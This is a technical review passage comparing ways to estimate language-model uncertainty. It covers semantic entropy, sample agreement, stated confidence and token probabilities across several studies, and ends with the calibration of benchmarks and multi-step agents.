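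They tested both versions on six chat-tuned open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary word problems. The models answered in one sentence, without the passages that accompany some of the questions. The researchers drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and scored them against a separate answer generated at 0.1. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. The AUROCs are averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

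| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The version that only counts answers was needed because GPT-4's API didn't expose token probabilities. It performed about as well as the version that uses them, probably for the same reason that weighted votes didn't help PaLM. Semantic entropy also scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, so the variation in these models' answers still carried a good deal of information after chat tuning.

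Farquhar and colleagues use the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes answered KRAS G12D.

### Scoring degrees of similarity

Answers don't always fall into neat groups. "Olympia" and "Greece" are related but not equivalent answers to the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. An entailment model's judgements can also be inconsistent, with A matching B and B matching C but A not matching C. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, therefore skip the grouping and give every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, such as the average probability, under the entailment model, that each answer entails the other.

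Suppose a model gives three answers: "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". The first two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to "Corinth". One score for an answer is its average similarity to all three answers, including itself, which counts as 1. This gives (1 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.67, for each Olympia answer and (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.40, for "Corinth".

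Another score treats the answers as points in a network, with links weighted by similarity, and estimates the number of clusters. It divides each similarity by the square root of the product of the two answers' total similarities, then adds up the positive eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue roughly measures how much of the network one cluster accounts for. The total is 1 if all the answers are identical and 3 if no two are related. In the example it is 1.83, equivalent to a little under two distinct answers.

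The number of clusters and semantic entropy each give one score for the whole question, so all three answers get the same score. Average similarity and answer frequency score individual answers, so average similarity can favour "Olympia" over "Corinth". The paper calls the first kind of score uncertainty and the second confidence, and finds that confidence is a better guide to whether a particular answer is right.

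The researchers drew 20 answers to each question and measured the accuracy of the remaining answers as a program rejected more of the uncertain questions. The table gives the average accuracy over all rejection levels on TriviaQA for two open models.

| Order in which the program rejects questions | Llama | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.2% | 76.2% |
| P(True) | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Number of meanings | 78.8% | 91.4% |
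| Semantic entropy, with string probabilities | 79.2% | 94.0% |
| Average similarity | 85.3% | 93.1% |
| Best possible order | 87.0% | 96.5% |

Average similarity, which uses only text, clearly beat semantic entropy on Llama but did slightly worse on Llama 2. The researchers also applied their scores to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, where they couldn't compute semantic entropy in its original form. On real Google queries, similarity scores raised GPT-3.5's average from 62.7% to about 75%; the highest possible average was 90.7%.

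None of these numbers is the probability that an answer is correct. An average similarity of 0.67 doesn't mean a 67% chance of being correct, and entropy isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues show that a simple correction fitted on labelled questions can turn their scores into usable probabilities.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography may contain a correct birthplace and an invented degree, so one confidence score for the whole text isn't much help. Two sampled biographies also rarely make exactly the same claims, so grouping samples by entailment would put nearly every one in its own group.

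*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks the statements in one answer against further samples from the same model. Facts the model has learned well should recur in most samples, while invented details should vary and may contradict each other. On articles written by GPT-3 and annotated for errors by people, the method could outperform scores computed from token probabilities. It uses no outside database, so it misses false claims that the model repeats across samples.

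The cheapest version works on words. As *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes it, the program takes one answer at temperature 0 and a set of samples at a high temperature, then measures how predictable the answer's words are given the samples. *SelfCheck-Eval* uses a similar word count and adds the answer itself to the samples, so that no word has a count of zero. It estimates a word's probability as

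(count + 1) / (total words + size of the vocabulary)

If the texts contain 500 words, 150 of them distinct, a surname that appears six times gets a probability of 7/650, or 0.011, and a surname that appears only in the answer gets 2/650, or 0.003. The second surname is more likely to be made up. To allow for synonyms, the method then adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. Counting words ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "the bank sued the company" from "the company sued the bank".

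Farquhar and colleagues compared claims instead. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online, then extracted 150 claims and marked them true or false by hand. Regenerating each sentence didn't work, because GPT-4 might describe a person's family one time and their profession the next, which is a change of topic rather than a disagreement about facts. A model therefore wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions.

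This ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True) adapted to long texts. However, P(True) had a narrow lead once the program had rejected the 20% of claims that each method rated least reliable. With only 150 claims, small differences between methods mean little. Four answers can split in only five ways (all alike, three to one, two to two, two and two singles, or all different), so the entropy for a single question can take only five values.

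### How much ten samples can tell

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the frequency of that answer across k samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / k). For p = 0.7 and ten samples, that is √0.021, or about 0.14. The model will give the answer five times or fewer in about 15% of batches of ten, and nine or ten times in another 15%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

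Sampling noise also worsens the Brier score, even for a perfectly calibrated model. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected squared error of 0.21 when its confidence is exactly 0.7. Estimating that confidence from ten samples adds the estimate's variance of 0.021, for a total of 0.231.

Chat tuning also makes agreement less informative, because samples from a confident model rarely differ. If tuning raises an answer's share from 0.70 to 0.95, as in the earlier example, the chance that all ten samples give that answer rises from 3% (0.70¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰). Most questions of this kind then get a score of 1, which temperature scaling can't change. Ten identical answers also don't establish that the true share is close to 1, since a share of 0.74 still produces them about 5% of the time.

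Entropy computed from sample shares is also too low on average, because samples often miss rare meanings. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for large samples, in which the shortfall is (r − 1) / 2n for r possible meanings and n samples. With ten samples, the shortfall is about 0.05 for two meanings and 0.2 for five, so the estimate is furthest below the true entropy for questions with the most possible meanings. In the Paris example, where the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, ten samples all agree 35% of the time and give an entropy of zero. The average estimate over all batches of ten is 0.27, and the true entropy is 0.33.

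*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found the same shortfall in language models by comparing count-based semantic entropy at small sample sizes with a reference computed from 100 samples and their probabilities. Its correction for meanings missing from the samples can overshoot when a very rare meaning appears early, because the estimated number of missing meanings is then too high. *SENECA* (2026) also estimates the probability of unseen meanings and is designed for small samples. It notes that no method can estimate entropy without bias in all cases, and that an older estimator may be better when samples are plentiful.

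A better entropy estimate doesn't necessarily rank answers much better. If every question's entropy were underestimated by the same amount, correcting it would change neither the order of the questions nor the AUROC. Correction improves the ranking only to the extent that the underestimate differs between questions.

### When the grouping is wrong

The entailment model that judges whether answers are equivalent can introduce errors. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the model wrongly classifies one as different, semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 and the answer frequency falls from 1 to 0.9. Wrongly grouping two answers that differ has the opposite effect and hides a real disagreement.

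Strict two-way entailment tends to split answers that agree but differ in detail. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Whether the day matters depends on why the person is asking, so no fixed rule can settle it.

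Lin and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which counts two answers as similar if they don't contradict each other. This rule can understate uncertainty. When asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers including "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". None of these contradicts the others, so the looser rule indicated low uncertainty, although most of the answers were poor. The entailment rule indicated high uncertainty for this question and performed better across the experiments.

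Even a perfect judge would report disagreement where several answers are right, as with the primes below 208. One of the paper's examples is the year the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, since the game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season.

### Errors that every sample repeats

More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but that frequency may have little to do with whether the answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, about 95% of a thousand samples will contain that wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't help with such systematic errors, which can come from common misconceptions in the training data.

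They argue that confabulations are nonetheless a main category of error, because semantic entropy, which detects only arbitrary errors, beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters released by 2023. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stay about as frequent or even increase. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors on 100 questions, 10 of them consistent, and a larger one makes 15, again with 10 consistent. Measuring agreement could expose at most 30 of the small model's errors (75%) and 5 of the larger model's (a third). Four kinds of detection method all struggled with the consistent errors, so the problem isn't limited to methods that rely on sampling.

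Another way to measure agreement is to change the question slightly between samples. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is much younger. It wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 92%, so sampling the same prompt again would mostly repeat the mistake. Across four paraphrases of the question, GPT-3 answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, with a probability of at least 83% each time. The method gave the original answer a confidence of 0.50.

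With plain sampling, the share of samples that give an answer estimates how often the model gives that answer to one exact prompt. Sampling over paraphrases averages this over several ways of asking, which can expose answers that depend on a particular wording. But a misconception that the model repeats under every phrasing still gets a share near 1.

Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four question-answering sets, and their method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half on average compared with the baselines. On news summaries, GPT-3's ECE was 0.386 with token probabilities, 0.393 with plain sampling and 0.214 with the new method. The gain comes from more than paraphrasing, because the best settings usually also raised the sampling temperature above its starting value of 0.7, which spreads the answers out and counteracts some of the overconfidence.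 The researchers chose these settings, and the similarity measure for plain sampling, using 30 labelled questions at a time.

Another way to detect errors that a model repeats consistently is to ask a second model. *SAC3* (2023) combines rephrased questions with answers from a separate verifier model. In the paper's example, the verifier correctly answers that 3691 is prime, contradicting the first model. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that consistent errors often differ between models, and that adding evidence from a verifier's internal activations improved detection in three model families. Reading activations requires an open verifier model, whereas comparing answers works with any two APIs.

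### The cost of k runs

Sampling k answers takes at least k times as much compute as generating one, which matters most for reasoning models because a single run already uses a lot. Checking which answers mean the same thing adds less. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which could require up to 90 entailment checks (one in each direction), but Kuhn and colleagues compared each new answer with only one member of each group, using a model far smaller than the one that wrote the answers.

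A few samples give much of the benefit of many. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 reasoning traces gave most of the accuracy gain from 40, and the improvement in calibration that Gao and colleagues measured levelled off at about five samples. Lin and colleagues got good rankings with three. These results describe average performance over many questions, and the score for any one question is still imprecise. With three samples, an answer that appears at all can only have a frequency of 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

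Another way to reduce computation is to make each sample more informative. Ordinary sampling often repeats the same meaning and finds rare alternatives only by chance. Aichberger and colleagues start from one answer and use the entailment model to find the tokens that matter most to its meaning, such as "Einstein" in a sentence about relativity. They replace such a token with one that changes the meaning but is still likely under the language model, then have the model finish the sentence. Because this produces more disagreement than ordinary sampling, they weight each result by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the search procedure. On free-form question answering, they report better results than existing methods with the least computation. The method requires access to token probabilities and the ability to insert a token into the model's answer, so it suits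 open models but not text-only APIs.

Labelled data can also improve confidence estimates from samples already collected. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, point out that anyone deploying a model will normally test it on labelled questions first. They used such questions to train a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. Its inputs were the model's stated confidence, how often the model had been right on the 20 most similar labelled questions, and three agreement scores from 21 samples per question: semantic entropy, a similarity-graph score and a related kind of entropy. The table shows AUROC for GPT-4.1, with the best of the three agreement scores in the first column.

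| Questions | Best agreement score alone | Classifier without agreement scores | Classifier with agreement scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| SciQ (four options) | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |

The 20 extra samples helped most on SimpleQA, raising the classifier's AUROC by 0.115, and added only about 0.02 on the two multiple-choice sets. A model choosing from a short list can give only a few different answers, and it may well pick the same wrong option every time. The classifier also outputs a probability, with an ECE between 0.008 and 0.040 on these four sets, so readers can treat its output directly as a confidence. It has to be trained separately for each kind of question, but training takes almost no compute compared with generating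 the samples.

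## The three signals compared on the same questions

Mbacke and colleagues found that adding agreement between samples improved a classifier that already used the model's stated confidence, so the two signals contain partly different information. Comparisons of the signals on their own have given conflicting results. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than answer frequency, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement could rank answers far better than a stated percentage. Both can be true, since calibration and discrimination are different properties. But later studies also disagree when they use the same measure, and some of them show why.

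### Stated confidence against agreement

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* tested 24 methods that estimate uncertainty from a model's text alone. It used four models (two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini), and each answered 500 questions from each of four sets. TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage) ask for free-form answers. The fourth set is the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The models generally reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the free-form answers were correct.

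The table shows averages over the twelve combinations of model and free-form set. The agreement scores measure how well one answer, generated at a temperature near 0, matches five samples generated at temperature 1.

| Confidence score | Replies per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage for a single answer | 1 | 0.722 | 23.5% |
| Percentages for two candidate answers | 1 | 0.746 | 21.0% |
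| Percentages for several candidates and "None of the above", adding up to 100 | 1 | 0.771 | 14.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 | 15.6% |
| Best-ranking agreement score (SelfCheckGPT) | 6 | 0.783 | 15.1% |
| Percentages for several candidates, combined over samples | 5 | 0.825 | 8.6% |

A single reply giving percentages for several candidate answers ranked answers almost as well as the best agreement score, using about a sixth of the compute. The wording of the request mattered more than the choice of agreement formula. The three numerical prompts differed by 0.05 in AUROC, while the eleven agreement scores ranged from 0.756 to 0.783. Asking for a phrase such as "I am not very sure" instead of a number did worst, with an AUROC of 0.698 and an ECE of 25.4%.

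The ECE column is less reliable for the agreement scores because most of them aren't probabilities. The researchers had to convert them into probabilities, using 50 questions set aside for tuning, and relied mainly on AUROC to compare those methods.

The last row's strong result probably reflects agreement among the replies as well as stated confidence. The method groups the five replies by meaning, averages the stated confidence for each group and answers with the highest-scoring group. On CoQA this sometimes made calibration worse, and the paper's explanation is that a few inconsistent replies pull the combined confidence down.

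On CoQA, GPT-5 mini answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, and its single stated percentage had an ECE of 1.0%. Combining five replies made the model underconfident, which raised the ECE to 10.8%, but it also raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.727. The combined replies are therefore better for choosing which answers to check, while the single percentage is better for displaying next to an answer.

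The opposite problem appeared on HotpotQA. The smaller Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, got only 26% of these questions right, and its ECE was 64% when it gave a single percentage as its confidence. Asking it for percentages for several candidate answers cut the ECE to 20%, possibly because "None of the above" let it express doubt about all of its candidates.

Agreement among samples did much worse on multiple choice. Semantic entropy fell to an AUROC of 0.692 on TruthfulQA, while a single reply giving percentages for two candidate answers reached 0.800. The best method there had the model write an explanation for every option and then compare them, and it reached 0.858. Mbacke and colleagues had also found that agreement added little on multiple choice.

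The evaluation leaves out token probabilities, although the Qwen3 models have open weights and anyone running them can read every one.

### Two samples and a percentage

The evaluation also tested methods that combine the signals. One, SteerConf, repeats each question under prompts that push the model towards caution or boldness. It then multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how stable that confidence was and by the share of replies that gave the most common answer. Its average AUROC of 0.826 was the best of all the methods. However, GPT-5 mini appeared to follow the cautious prompts too closely, and its ECE on CoQA reached 44%.

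A simpler mixture works about as well as anyone could ask. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. They drew ten replies to each question, each with its own reasoning trace, answer and percentage, and then repeatedly picked smaller batches from the ten to see how each score improved with more samples. They computed three scores for the most common answer:

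- agreement, the share of replies that gave it
- stated confidence, averaged over only the replies that gave it
- the plain average of these two numbers

The table gives AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

| Questions | Stated, 1 reply | Stated, 8 replies | Agreement, 2 replies | Agreement, 8 replies | Both, 2 replies | Both, 8 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
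| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Using both signals with two replies worked better than using either signal alone with eight, in all three groups of subjects. This matters for reasoning models because each extra reply requires generating another long trace.

Combining agreement with stated confidence helps partly because agreement between two replies can only be 0.5 or 1, which divides the questions into two groups but can't rank them within a group. Suppose the replies to one question agree and state 85%, while the replies to another disagree and the chosen one states 95%. Averaging the two signals gives scores of 0.925 and 0.725. Since most stated percentages are close together, agreement determines a question's group and the percentages rank the questions within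 it. Changing the weights hardly affected the result as long as both signals had some weight.

Repeated sampling and self-assessment were also least correlated when there were few samples, especially in mathematics, where combining them helped most. They converged with more samples, as one would expect if both are noisy measures of the same underlying uncertainty.

Del and colleagues conclude that agreement doesn't overtake stated confidence with up to eight replies, which is true on average but not for every task. On 60 problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, agreement reached 0.900 with eight replies and stated confidence reached 0.817. On law questions, stated confidence was barely better than chance and hardly improved with more replies (0.574 with one, 0.594 with eight), while agreement reached 0.668. Agreement was also slightly ahead in physics and engineering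 with eight replies.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, stated confidence did better than agreement for the reasoning models, the reverse of what Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. With five replies per question, the reasoning models had an AUROC of 0.759 from stated confidence and 0.682 from agreement, while GPT-3.5 had 0.548 and 0.927. GPT-3.5 got about a fifth of these problems wrong, often through slips that didn't recur. Reasoning models probably make far fewer slips, so a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones they repeat every time. One of the three reasoning models, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, fits this explanation well, since its agreement score rose only from 0.570 with two replies to 0.597 with eight.

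Del and colleagues also compared two reasoning settings of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, at matched token budgets. Agreement between samples was a markedly weaker signal when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, while stated confidence stayed strong. When reasoning at length, the model may already try and discard the alternatives that would otherwise show up as disagreement between samples. Welch and colleagues found that agreement improved with reasoning in vision-language models, so this pattern isn't general.

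All of these figures measure discrimination, which is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The average of the share of matching samples and the stated confidence isn't a probability of being right, and converting it into one requires questions with known answers.

### Token probabilities against stated confidence

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) is the most careful comparison of these two signals. It mainly finds that which signal performs better depends on the text that precedes the answer when researchers score it, a detail most papers barely discuss. Researchers have to choose this text because a token probability is always the probability of some text given the text before it.

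Kim and Kang tested five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, so one reply supplied both the answer and the stated confidence. They kept the answer and stated confidence fixed and computed the answer's token probability, corrected for length, after three different openings. They then checked each score against the same record of right and wrong answers.

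| Score given to the same answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 43.3% |
| Token probability after the bare question and "Answer:" | 0.568 | 30.9% |
| Token probability after the bare question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.549 | 29.7% |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 30.8% |

A researcher using the bare question would report that stated confidence ranks answers much better, while one using the original prompt would report the opposite. The evidence that the better signal changed was statistically clear in 8 of the 20 combinations. Rescaling can't explain this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers.

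The second and fourth rows have nearly identical ECEs, but their errors are in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, and they looked overconfident in all 20.

Chat models tend to open with a full sentence, which complicates multiple-choice tests and probably also lowers the chance that a reply to a bare question starts with "Paris". Kim and Kang's tests of individual prompt changes are consistent with this. When they added an instruction to give only a short guess, stated confidence went from leading by 0.153 in AUROC to trailing by 0.019. With the full confidence prompt, it trailed by 0.055. Moving the word "Answer:" from one side of the conversation to the other made little difference.

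A developer who reads the probabilities while the model writes its answer gets the better version, while pasting the finished answer into a fresh prompt and scoring it there may give the worse one. The shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, which fits the idea that it comes from the habits of chat models.

Kim and Kang tested stated confidence by putting answers after "Guess:" and having the model write only the probability. The probabilities barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they changed with how a correct answer was written. They were also biased towards the model's own wrong answers.

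The strongest argument for token probabilities is that they require no generation beyond the answer itself. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter have argued since 2024 that the log-probability of one greedy answer is a principled measure of uncertainty and can rival semantic entropy. They reason that if the user only wants to know how likely the model's top answer is to be wrong, the probability of that answer is enough, without the rest of the distribution. That probability still depends on how the answer is worded, so the argument works best where answers are short and have one natural form.

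Token probabilities also have finer gradations. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) studied models that classify text, for example to detect unsafe requests or invented facts, in settings where false alarms must be rare. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless cases, models using stated confidence caught an average of 15.5% of real cases when they reasoned and 10% when they didn't. The paper concludes that token probabilities are better for this purpose.

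A likely reason is that stated numbers are coarse. If a model states 100% for 4% of the harmless texts, no cutoff on the stated number can bring false alarms down to 1% unless it flags nothing. Token probabilities distinguish 0.9990 from 0.9999, so a developer can place the cutoff almost anywhere. AUROC averages over all cutoffs, so it can hide this difference.

One can also read a token probability from the model's verdict on an answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the likelihood of the chosen option with a True/False check by the same model on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of a school science question set. The figures use its default prompt and the average log-probability of the option's tokens.

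| Model | Brier score, answer likelihood | Brier score, True/False check | ECE, answer likelihood | ECE, True/False check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.269 | 0.204 | 13.4% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.427 | 0.370 | 38.3% | 33.9% |

The check did better for both models, but for the second, which was trained to reason at length, it was still worse than giving 50% confidence every time. Both signals are token probabilities, so how well token probabilities seem to work depends on which one a study uses.

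### Why the comparisons disagree

Some of the conflict comes from inconsistent names for the signals. Del and colleagues average the stated percentages of the replies that gave the most common answer and call the result verbalized confidence. Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to state better percentages, use the same formula but call it self-consistency, the term Del and colleagues use for agreement among replies.

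Wang and colleagues also have a score that sits between two categories. They end the prompt with "0." where the stated confidence should come and read the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. The score is

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), for d from 0 to 9

If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.7 and "6" a probability of 0.3 as the first digit of its stated confidence, the score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86. A single written reply would most often start with 9. Computing this form of stated confidence requires access to token probabilities. Supervised training raised the score's AUROC on mathematics from 0.836 to 0.877.

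A signal gets a better ECE when it is near the model's average accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions can determine which signal ranks best. In Kim and Kang's data, the token probability was better calibrated after the original prompt than after the bare question in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none where it got fewer than half right. For this reason, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) argues for comparing models at controlled accuracy, and applies the idea to stated confidence, P(True) and agreement.

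*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA set. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence had the lowest average error rate when the most confident answers were kept first, at 0.30 compared with 0.44 for agreement. The best signal therefore depended on the metric. With 50 questions, the uncertainty around all of these figures is wide, and the paper draws no firm ranking from them.

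A signal can also be missing. On 50 AIME problems, the same model gave a usable percentage for only three. Those three averaged 92%, although the model got almost none of the 50 right. Agreement across repeated samples was weak there too, but a program could still compute it.

Kim and Kang's default rule counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it, so "Paris, Texas" matches "Paris". Exact match is stricter and would reject even "the city of Paris". Some confidently stated answers move from right to wrong when the rule changes, and in some combinations that was enough to change which signal looked better. Free-form studies such as the systematic evaluation use another language model to grade answers, and that model also makes errors.

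Tian and colleagues had the model write its percentage in the same reply as the answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows the model its whole earlier response, including any working, and asks for a rating in a separate request. The full working gives the model more to judge, but also more text supporting the answer. Del and colleagues compared three ways of asking for confidence in the same reply with three ways of having the model rate its trace afterwards, and found that they usually differed by only a few points of AUROC. The exception was a prompt telling the model to look for hedging in the trace, and it performed worst in every subject.

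**Recalibration.** Before temperature scaling, comparing token probabilities with stated percentages on ECE mostly measures how overconfident each one is. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's stated confidence and answer frequency had nearly equal Brier scores on trivia and science questions in Tian and colleagues' tests. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* includes a temperature-scaled baseline, fitted on 20% of the questions. Kim and Kang compare uncorrected scores, and they note that computing ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, which a token probability need not be. This problem doesn't affect their AUROC results.

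When labelled questions are available, calibration is no longer a reason to prefer one signal, because a classifier like the one Mbacke and colleagues trained can turn any of them into a calibrated probability. The signals still differ in how well they rank answers and how much computation they take.

The better signal on trivia differed between the two models, so testing only one would have given the wrong ranking for the other. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.824 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.708 for GPT-5 mini. A single reply with percentages over several candidates had an AUROC of 0.701 for Qwen3 and 0.833 for GPT-5 mini. The systematic evaluation suggests that GPT-5 mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which could cause errors in a program that compares samples.

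Most of the comparisons above use short answers, so they are a poor guide to which signal would work best for a long answer, such as a page of legal advice.

### What benchmark builders adopted

Benchmarks that compare many companies' models can't use token probabilities because not every API supplies them. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, measures calibration in two ways. In one, the model states a percentage with its answer. In the other, it answers each question 100 times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of replies that give that answer. Accuracy rose with both signals, but the models consistently overstated their confidence.

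Asking 100 times gives a standard error of at most 0.05 for the share, compared with 0.16 for ten samples, so the plot of accuracy against frequency is much less noisy. It also costs 100 times as much as asking once for a stated percentage. A company can afford this when testing its own models on short answers, but it is much less affordable for an outsider testing a reasoning model.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions published in 2025, uses only stated confidence. The model gives a percentage from 0 to 100 with each answer, and the benchmark reports calibration error alongside accuracy. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE, which uses the average gap.

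On a test this hard, calibration error depends heavily on accuracy. If a model always states 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 10% to 50% halves its calibration error, from 80 points to 40. To tell whether stated confidence has improved, a reader would need the AUROC or the calibration error at matched accuracy.

The best argument for testing stated confidence is that the people and programs that use a model usually see only its text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make this point and want researchers to evaluate stated confidence in its own right, with standard prompts and scoring. They also want every benchmark to include a calibration score beside its main score. They still consider token probabilities important for analysing and training models and for systems that can read them.

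One explanation for the neglect of calibration is how benchmarks award points. Most give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing would beat abstaining only above a 50% chance of being right. This scoring rewards a model for accurately estimating its chance of being right, whichever signal it uses.

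### When the output is a series of actions

An agent is a system in which a language model plans and carries out a task using tools such as a web browser or a file system. It may take dozens of steps to produce a result, so measuring confidence only in the last message is too late to prevent a mistake at step three. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring confidence at every step doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can be calibrated at each step and still be badly calibrated about the whole task.

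Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 90% confidence at each one, and is right at each step 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets every step right in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of runs. If its errors all fall in the same runs, it gets every step right in 90% of runs. If each run contains exactly one error, and these errors are spread evenly across the ten steps, it never gets every step right. The stated confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step in all three cases, but multiplying the ten values gives 35%, which is correct only in the first. In practice, each step builds on the agent's earlier output, so errors tend to be related, and the product is a poor estimate of how often the agent gets every step right.

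Their alternative is to group runs by how far along they are and measure calibration separately at each checkpoint. In tests on real records of up to 50 steps from four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. Suppose an agent always states 70%. If runs succeed 80% of the time when measured at an early checkpoint and 60% at a late one, the pooled success rate is 70% and the ECE is zero, even though the agent is overconfident at the late checkpoint.

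The other two signals also have practical problems here. Measuring agreement means running the task several times, which multiplies an already large amount of computation and isn't possible when an action can't be undone, such as sending an email. Two runs may also reach the same result by different routes, so a program that compares individual actions would wrongly report disagreement. Token probabilities cover the text of an action, but some of the uncertainty comes from tools and websites that return unexpected results, which no signal taken from the model's own output can capture in advance.

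Rare actions are a further difficulty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that frontier models can take actions they give a very low probability, and that standard calibration metrics won't detect them. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 steps, the error hardly changes an average over those steps, but at 50 steps per task it happens once in every 200 tasks.
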